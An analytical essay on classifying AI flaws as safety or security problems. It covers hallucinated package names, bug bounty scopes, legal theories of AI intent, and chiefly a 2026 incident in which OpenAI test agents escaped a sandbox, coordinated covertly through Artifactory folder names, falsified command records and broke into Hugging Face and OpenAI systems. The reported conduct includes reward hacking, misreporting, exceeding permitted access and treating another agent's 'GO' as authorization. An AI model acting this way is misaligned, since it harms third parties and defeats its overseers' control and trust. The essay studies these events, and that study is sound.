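Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, followed this flaw from discovery to exploitation. In April 2026 he gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Spracklen and colleagues had found an average of 5.2% for the commercial models of 2024, so the rate had fallen only modestly in two years. Newer models, or agents that look packages up before naming them, may do better.

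An attacker can register the names that models invent most often. All five models invented the same 104 names, so registering one could catch users of every model.

Churilov reported an earlier version of his list on April 29 to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that checks packages for threats. He had more trouble reaching npm, because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and its support portal sent people to a bug bounty program that didn't suit academic findings. Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Four of the others begin with a prefix that only the organization behind Ember, a JavaScript tool, can use. PyPI's team said its rules left 41 of the Python names open.

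The Ember names show that the difference between a defect and a vulnerability may have little to do with the model. The model makes the same kind of mistake when it invents an Ember package as when it invents any other. An npm registry rule keeps the Ember mistakes harmless, and if npm dropped it, four defects would become vulnerabilities.

Churilov's list became public by accident the day after he reported it, and it stayed public for six months. In November he checked whether this had helped attackers. People had registered 25 of the 2,282 names the models had invented, including one of the 104 on the list and 24 of the 2,178 that had never been public. Publication made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. The models had also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

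Churilov did not inspect most of the new packages, and he declines to guess at their owners' motives because researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers away. Sorting these cases by intent would therefore yield one clear attack, at least one apparent name reservation and many cases where the intent is unknown. It is much easier to check whether an outsider can register a name. An advocate of the intent-based split could reasonably use that as the test and call a defect a security problem once somebody could exploit it. But the label would then depend on opportunity, and it could apply before anyone intended harm.

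Flaws in conventional software can go from discovery to attack much faster. In the summer of 2026, Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, had the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search the source code of WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites. According to CyberInsider, he adapted a prompt designed for difficult math problems and told the model not to look at records of past changes. The model found a chain of mistakes, now known as wp2shell, that let someone without an account run commands on a website's server.

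WordPress released a fix on July 17. Attackers were probing websites that evening, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), and Searchlight Cyber dates the first full-scale attacks to less than two days after the fix. The programmers' mistake was just as exploitable on July 16, but far fewer people knew about it. Attackers can find a flaw by studying its fix, so releasing this one increased the danger to every website that hadn't installed it.

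WordPress could fix the mistake, but a developer can't remove an invented package name from a model as cleanly. Churilov thinks models may invent the same names because they learn from the same public text or apply the same naming conventions too broadly. If so, retraining one company's model wouldn't stop the others from inventing those names.

### Where to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw has to report it somewhere before anyone knows whether an attacker will use it. Ordinary software has a well-established routine for this, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before telling the public. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed an equivalent for AI and defined a flaw as any unexpected behavior outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". The intent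 here is the designer's, and the definition doesn't require an attacker.

In 2025 Longpre and other researchers called for a common way to disclose AI flaws of all kinds. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into an online form in *FLARE-AI*, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. Researchers often didn't know where to send a report. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, had 53. There was also little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when their models probably had the same flaw. If Churilov had told only one company about the 104 shared names, the other three might never have learned of them.

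Longpre and colleagues' glossary defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference is that safety engineers use the term "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability".

Their form accepts both and sorts them with three yes-or-no questions at the start. The first is whether the flaw has already caused harm. The second is whether someone with bad intent could use it, which a researcher can usually answer, though she could only guess whether anyone will. The third is whether the report involves sexual images of children. If it does, the form directs her to the proper authorities, because even holding such images as evidence can be illegal.

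This is a good use of intent, because it shapes the report without deciding whether anyone will accept it. There is still little evidence that the form works. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to improvements, but Longpre and colleagues leave measuring whether the form gets more flaws reported or fixed to future work.

### What the bounties pay for

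AI companies that pay for reports are more selective. A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw in a company's product. When OpenAI started one in 2023, it wrote in the rules that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't individual, discrete bugs, TechTarget reported.

OpenAI still keeps many of these issues out of its security process. Its policy is to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, only to exploitable flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software (OpenAI, 2025). The policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations.

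In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for reports of serious safety problems and abuse, including some that wouldn't qualify for its security program (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the harm is plausible and material, so a report of an agent deleting a customer's database could qualify.

But OpenAI's safety program also covers cases that are security problems under both splits. These include planted text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak her private information, if the attack works at least half the time, and flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information. In both cases, someone may be attacking the system on purpose. OpenAI seems to use "safety" here for problems specific to AI products and "security" for problems any software company might have. This third distinction depends on neither intent nor the direction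 of harm. OpenAI's two teams can also pass reports to each other, so it matters less if a researcher picks the wrong program.

Google started a dedicated bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, and that Google wants people to report content problems through the products themselves. The exclusion of prompt injection is only partial. Longpre and colleagues found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were eligible, and the bounty covers attacks that leak a victim's data or change it without permission.

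The table applies both companies' rules to five reports. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the published scope.

| What the researcher reports | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted text makes a victim's agent leak her data** | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time | AI bounty |
| **An agent deletes a user's data with no attacker involved** | Safety bounty, if the harm is plausible and material | Probably the product's feedback tool |
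| **A user gets access to data beyond her permissions** | Security bounty | Probably the AI bounty |
| **A model invents a package name** | Probably the safety bounty, case by case | Probably the product's feedback tool |
| **A jailbreak makes a chatbot use rude language** | Neither | The product's feedback tool |

Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for showing that an attacker can change a victim's data in one of its main products. If the product made the same change without an attacker, the researcher would probably have to report it through the feedback tool and earn nothing. Google puts security and abuse in one program, so it isn't trying to separate safety from security, but for accidents its rules have much the same effect as the intent-based split.

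Both companies have good reasons to be selective. An engineer can fix a vulnerability in a server and check that the fix works, but there is no comparable repair for a model that is sometimes wrong. OpenAI's highest rewards go to conventional security. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company raised these rewards in November 2026 and added a bonus for high-quality reports. OpenAI says a reliable demonstration helps engineers by showing when someone can exploit the bug and what would happen.

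Demonstrations may also help companies cope with the volume of reports. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in a separate program for open-source software because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. A form that accepts every kind of flaw could lead to the same problem.

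However, asking for proof of exploitation also has a drawback. To show the whole attack working, Churilov would have had to upload a package under one of the names he found and wait for a stranger to install it. He deliberately registered none of them.

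## Misbehavior nobody designed: the Hugging Face break-in

An invented package name does harm only after a person registers it and uploads malware. But in July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack that no person had ordered. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own network.

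The case is hard to classify under either way of separating safety from security. The agents used stolen credentials and falsified records, as attackers do, but no human attacker was directing them. They also harmed two companies, one of which had built them.

### A test that some agents couldn't pass

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets software with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. The agents could install software packages only through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network.

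Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to keep working on hard problems for a long time and to collaborate with other agents.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible, because the weakness an agent had to use didn't let anyone in. There were 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that could do their tasks mostly had no reason to look for help.

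OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. On the evening of July 8, one that was stuck asked for help by writing a request into the name of a folder in Artifactory. Other agents using Artifactory noticed and replied in the same way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that more than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used it, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

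The agents soon divided up the work. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. When agents were running out of time, others acting as recruiters pressed them to take such risks.

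### The break-in and its discovery

On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day an agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal credentials for the company's internal systems, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands there. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack.

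The agents eventually ran code on 41 "workers", the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator access to several clusters of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also took over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack.

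Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew at that point that a system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, according to Fortune (2026).

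On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its network. Investigators traced it to files the agents had stored online, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which suggested the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible.

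### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found something odder. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. ("Believed" and "wanted" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a task.)

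The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

OpenAI describes the behavior as reward hacking and traces it to training. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behavior more likely. Such cheating became more common over at least one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI also thinks that teaching models to work together through an official tool led them to improvise unofficial ones.

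Reward hacking doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior, though, because those that volunteered to fail their own tasks gave up their scores. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

Many agents also recognized that they were going too far. One wrote about the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized," but added that it still had a goal to reach. Another wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The paused agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give permission.

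Other agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't". A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. The agents that joined had often judged the attack unethical too. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because they were generally inclined to help other agents and believed the group's research would be useful.

If a person had written these notes, a prosecutor would use them to show intent. Whether they show intent in an AI agent depends on what it means for a machine to intend something, and anyone who separates safety from security by intent has to answer that question before classifying the event.

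The agents also tried to hide how they had got their flags. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the falsifications they saw were small tests. In the cases they examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. That counts against the most alarming interpretation, that the agents were plotting against the people in charge of them.

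### How much outsiders could check

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had a strong interest in how the incident was portrayed. The main independent check was the investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

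OpenAI gave them the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than three people could read, so they relied on AI agents for much of the reading. They describe that help as "often-unreliable". They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They couldn't run the research model, so they couldn't test how it would behave in other circumstances. Their data was missing a small fraction of the agents' activity, and they may have missed some falsified entries because more extensive falsification would be harder to notice.

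OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published account. It limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to 30. The investigators say that, apart from the omissions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

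The most important limit is that Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behavior arose, so OpenAI is the only source for the claim that training produced it by accident. Nothing they found contradicts that account. Their evidence about motive is stronger, because they could read what the agents wrote to each other.

### What the July repair fixed and missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July 8. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and by the end of the month an internal team had seen both the notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and noticed that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then the agents had made themselves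 administrators of Artifactory. Late on July 4, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working.

OpenAI's security team responded to the outage much as it would have to a human intruder. It took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to become administrators, and restricted the requests they could make. It also reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Rebuilding Artifactory happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

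As a response to an ordinary break-in, this was quick and mostly sensible. But the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board, or didn't realize how much it mattered, though colleagues had seen it twice. They fixed the security holes they knew about but didn't change the model. The research model had been in training while the notes and the internet access were working, and its agents soon found another way to leave notes.

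Agents also reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online. They looked for a way around OpenAI's repairs, whereas static on the line doesn't adapt when Alice adds a checksum to her messages. The security team was therefore right to treat the agents like intruders, but it wrongly assumed that the intrusion was over once it had locked them out.

Retraining the model wouldn't have been enough either. After the break-in, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would still have remained, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that started the break-in.

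OpenAI has since made both kinds of repair. It has put more barriers between its research machines and the internet, and it is training models to stop and report when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources. It is also expanding its use of software that reads the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it concluded this in hindsight, after improving the software's ability to spot this kind of behavior.

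### From "security incident" to "misalignment"

OpenAI changed its description of the break-in as it learned more. OpenAI (2026) published its first announcement under the heading "Security", called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", and mentioned alignment only briefly. By late August, the company's technical report had separate chapters on security and alignment. CyberScoop summarized the company as concluding that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

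In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" because the agents had compromised a whole platform. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard.

The first label, "security incident", wasn't wrong, since Hugging Face did have a security problem. But it focuses attention on how somebody got in, and the answer was a list of holes to close. Calling the break-in "misalignment" leads people to ask what else the same models might have done.

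*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of other organizations about its models' activity. Some of this activity, such as bypassing access controls, was familiar to any security team. But OpenAI also described "agent spam", in which agents post on other people's websites and may alter information there, leaving the owners to clean up. OpenAI said such conduct "falls outside traditional security categories".

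Agent spam is clearly a safety problem under either split, because nobody intended it and the harm goes from the system to the world. The trouble in practice was that a company looking only for break-ins would have had no reason to count it, and a website owner with a page full of strange messages might not have known whom to tell.

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the behavior of agents does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", so it is adding a procedure for misalignment to its plan for responding to AI safety incidents. The procedure will set out which behavior staff must report, which safety and security teams must respond, and who can stop a test. This addresses what went wrong in June and July, when the people who had seen the message board and the people repairing Artifactory didn't combine what they knew. Staff also won't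 have to decide whether a problem is one of safety or security before they ask for help.

### Three systems to classify

The two splits give different answers for the three systems involved. The table assumes that the direction split counts any harm to a system from outside as a security problem, malicious or not.

| System | By intent | By direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face's platform** | Safety if only people can intend harm, otherwise possibly security | Security |
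| **The agents, as something OpenAI built** | Safety if only people can intend harm, otherwise possibly security | Safety |
| **OpenAI's own research network** | Safety if only people can intend harm, otherwise possibly security | Depends on the system boundary |

Sorting by intent gives the whole event one label, but Hugging Face couldn't have known which label to use. On July 16 it knew only that AI agents had broken in. It could naturally have assumed that a criminal or a hostile government was directing them, which would have made the event a security problem. On July 20 OpenAI told Hugging Face that the agents were probably OpenAI's own, and it turned out that nobody had been directing them. If only people can intend harm, the break-in then became a safety problem, although nothing about the 41 workers had changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described this awkward case as an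 "accidental attack".

If security is defined by the direction of harm, Hugging Face had a security problem from the start, because something outside its system had damaged it. The UK government's definition and Qi and colleagues' definition both limit security to malicious attackers. Anyone using them would have to decide whether the agents were malicious before calling one of the most serious break-ins of the year a security problem for Hugging Face.

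The direction of harm is just as clear for OpenAI, which developed the agents. Its system got out and harmed other people's systems, so OpenAI had a safety problem. Hugging Face could fix the security holes in its own servers, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents or train them differently.

OpenAI's own network is the difficult case. From July 9, agents tampered with Artifactory to try to run their own code on the machines they were supposed to hack. On July 19, other agents, running on a different internal model, used material the earlier ones had left behind. They gained full control of a cluster of research machines and reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud services. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts models had created and disable 311 storage areas agents had used for messages to clear them out.

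Whether this was safety or security by direction depends on where OpenAI draws the boundary:

- **Around the agents alone:** the network is part of the world, and the agents harmed it. That is a safety problem.
- **Around the network alone:** the agents are untrusted software that OpenAI let in, and they harmed the system. That is a security problem.
- **Around both:** the harm began and ended inside the system. SEMA has a category for this, but the ordinary directional split doesn't.

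OpenAI's new security measures mostly follow the second option. They treat code written by a model as untrusted and assume that an agent may take control of any one machine. The company's alignment work fits the first option better, because it concerns what the agents do to everything around them. OpenAI needs both kinds of work, so it has no reason to use one boundary for every purpose. But two of its teams could then correctly describe the same event in different ways.

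OpenAI's September update added another case of this kind, in which agents in the research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Loss of confidentiality is a standard security failure, but OpenAI's own agents caused this one while trying to do their work, without any outsider taking the data.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

Many people said the agents had gone rogue, but several commentators objected. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, argues that systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get around restrictions and hack into servers. He blames OpenAI's "sloppiness". Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, writes that "so-called rogue agents" do what they are programmed to do.

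In a post, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, takes a position in between. It says that nobody told the model to attack Hugging Face, but that attacking was the most effective way to reach the goal people had set. Unlike Newport, it doesn't accuse anyone of negligence at the time.

Newport is right that OpenAI had asked for hacking, which makes the break-in less surprising. An agent that had learned to write poetry would have been much less likely to break into another company's servers. But the task was to hack a particular piece of software in a particular way. The agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face had written that its instructions covered the assigned target and not an outside company. If it could tell the difference, it is hard to argue that it was just doing the assignment.

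There is little evidence that the agents had turned against their developer, as the word "rogue" can also suggest. Even when they broke into OpenAI's network, the only purpose that OpenAI describes in detail was to complete a test. They disobeyed OpenAI while pursuing a goal it had given them, and this did as much damage to Hugging Face as a rebellion would have.

### California's lawsuit

The dispute over the word "rogue" has legal consequences, because a company might hope that calling its agents rogue makes it look like a victim. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without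 proper oversight.

A case under hacking law might have been difficult. A commentator quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* pointed out that hacking a website breaks the law only if somebody does it knowingly. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had been in Hugging Face's servers until a week after they had left.

California relies instead on two older kinds of law. Under the first, which prohibits unfair business practices, the state says that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. The second prohibits public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers the community. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta considers OpenAI's practices a nuisance because they could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. Bonta wants a judge to order the company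 to change those practices, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties.

Neither theory requires the state to show that an AI agent intended anything, or that OpenAI wanted anyone to get hurt. The nuisance claim is based on the direction of harm, from a company's experiments to the public. Intent still matters in a different way, because the state accuses OpenAI in its complaint of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The intent-based split has no category for damage caused by knowingly taking a risk with other people's computers. Such damage isn't intended, but it would be strange to call it a pure accident.

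The evidence about what OpenAI knew is mixed. Its own timeline shows that staff saw warning signs in May and June, but not that its leaders understood them. According to a summary of a New York Times investigation that Marcus reproduces, two employees had warned top executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the tests of new models. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. If a court accepts that account, OpenAI will find it much harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack.

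California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state further alleges that the company failed to cooperate with the investigation and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The court has not yet tested these claims.

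OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company takes misalignment seriously and has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged with the attorney general's office. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the attack was foreseeable, since OpenAI could have prepared for a danger that every laboratory has identified.

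## Whether an AI system can be the adversary

No person ordered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. People who separate safety from security by intent must therefore decide whether the AI agents themselves could be adversaries before they can classify it as an accident or an attack. California can sue OpenAI without settling that question, because it doesn't have to show that an agent intended anything.

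One answer is that only people have intentions, so anything a model does without human orders is an accident. Another is that a model can have intentions in a practical sense that engineers can test. A third is that an adversary is anything that keeps searching for a way past a defense, whether or not it has intentions.

### Only people have intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) raises a concern about a gap in American law. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot falsely attributes a list of made-up crimes to a politician, there is no state of mind to prove, so the company behind the chatbot might escape liability.

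The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin would judge the people and companies behind a program by objective standards such as reasonable care. A court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have chosen the training data more carefully, added a filter or tested the model for longer. People could be liable for what a program does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering it to others when they could foresee harm.

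Courts examine a human speaker's state of mind partly to protect free speech, because people who feared a lawsuit over every honest mistake might keep quiet. Ayres and Balkin point out that today's programs have no such freedom to protect, so the main reason for examining a speaker's state of mind doesn't apply to them.

Under this approach, a court would judge OpenAI's conduct in the break-in. It would ask whether a reasonable company would have let so many hacking agents share a package store, and it could answer without deciding what the agents meant when they wrote about authorization.

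*The Conscience Fallacy* goes further in tracing a model's conduct back to people. It argues that a model that "goes rogue" has crossed a line people drew, in a situation they didn't foresee, and that another company's policy might allow the same behavior. It compares training to building a speed bump, which keeps slowing drivers after the engineer has gone home. A model likewise carries the judgments of the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drafted its principles. The paper holds each of them accountable according to what they knew and could have done about it.

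This describes part of the July case well. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack the software inside the test and nothing outside it, so the agents violated a limit that people had set. But *The Conscience Fallacy* concedes that training sometimes produces behavior that none of the contributors anticipated. Tracing such behavior to people shows who should be held responsible for it, but doesn't show that anyone intended it.

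If only people have intentions, emergent misbehavior is a safety matter by default, and Lin and colleagues classify it that way. However, "accident" then covers both a car that fails to detect a pedestrian in the rain and 700 agents that collect stolen credentials. Objective standards can settle who should pay for the harm in either case, but they don't help an engineer predict what the system will do after she blocks the route it used last time. She needs that prediction to choose a defense.

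Ayres and Balkin also rule out AI intentions less firmly than their title suggests. Where a legal rule requires an intention, they propose that courts presume AI programs intend "the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions". Under that presumption, agents that run commands on another company's servers would count as intending to be there. The presumption is a legal fiction meant to stop companies from escaping liability, but anyone who used it to classify incidents could call the break-in an intentional attack.

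Other legal scholars pay more attention to the agents themselves. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes letting courts weigh several factors and treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. The proposal rests partly on experiments in which agents stuck to goals and formed strategies of their own.

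### A model can intend things

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without requiring consciousness. Suppose Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so growth was her reason for watering. More generally, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

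The definition separates goals from side effects. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. But he would still want to start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even though he knew the fire would.

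The definition also covers steps toward a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and operate the machine. If someone tries to switch it off before it finishes, it may also intend to resist.

The formal version compares two plans. Write π for the plan the agent follows, π̂ for an alternative, and Y for the outcomes in question. The agent intends Y if, for some alternative:

*expected value of π ≤ expected value of π̂ when Y turns out as it would have under π*

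Y must also include only outcomes whose removal would break the inequality. Otherwise, Y could include Alice's car as well as the insurance money.

Suppose an agent believes it has a 60% chance of passing a test if it breaks into a company's server and reads how the scorer works, and a 10% chance if it stays out. It cares only about passing, which is worth 1.

1. **Compare the plans.** Breaking in is worth 0.6 and staying out is worth 0.1, so the agent breaks in.
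2. **Test the information.** Suppose the agent would learn how the scorer works whatever it did. Staying out would then be worth 0.6 as well, so the agent intended to get the information.
3. **Test the access.** Suppose the company would let the agent onto the server anyway. It could read the same files without breaking in, and staying out would again be worth 0.6. The agent therefore intended to gain access, as a means to the information.
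4. **Test the victim's loss.** Suppose the company would have to spend a week rebuilding its servers whatever the agent did. Staying out would still be worth only 0.1, so the agent didn't intend that loss. It was a side effect.

Some of the victim's losses aren't side effects, though. When the agent reads a company's private files as a means to its goal, the files are no longer confidential. Under this definition, the agent has intentionally breached the confidentiality that security is supposed to protect, even though it didn't want to make the company worse off.

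The real agents probably had more than one reason for acting as they did. The July agents that volunteered to fail their own tasks, for instance, can't have been acting only to pass them. Ward and colleagues allow for mixed reasons. In their example, a woman donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and none of these benefits would be enough on its own.

### Intention without malice

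If malice means wanting the victim to suffer, the agent in the example has none, but many human criminals have none either. A burglar who steals a laptop to sell would usually be just as happy if its owner got a free replacement, so by the same test he doesn't intend her loss. The burglary is still deliberate. Requiring malice in this strict sense would exclude most theft from security, including theft by people.

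Criminal law often uses a broader idea called indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from earlier work, a person who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Their own definition excludes indirect intent. If it were included, an agent that knew the company would have to rebuild its servers could be said to intend the rebuilding too.

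Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, drew a similar distinction when discussing the July break-in. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he thought "rogue" was a fair word for behavior so far from what OpenAI had wanted, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

An outsider can't directly observe what a model values, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioral test, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behavior. In one earlier experiment, an agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin hadn't been its reason for running there.

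Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. After he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. That suggests it had intended to get him medical help. To test the July agents, an experimenter with access to the research model could tell them how the scorer worked and see whether they still targeted Hugging Face.

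The test can mislead, because changing a prompt to guarantee one outcome can change other things as well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he knew. More likely, the extra sentence alerted it to what it was translating, or made it more cautious.

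The test is also very broad. A thermostat turns off the heating when the room is already warm, so by this standard it could intend to warm the room. Ward and colleagues reply that it makes more sense to describe a system as having intentions the more it behaves like a rational agent that adapts to many changes. That seems reasonable, but it makes intention a matter of degree, and someone would still have to decide how much intention an adversary needs.

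### Malicious answers from insecure code

The July agents acted on purpose without seeming to wish anyone harm. In 2025, Betley and colleagues had found something like the reverse, a model that gave malicious answers although nobody had trained it to. They called this "emergent misalignment".

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each followed by an answer containing a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. On subjects unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

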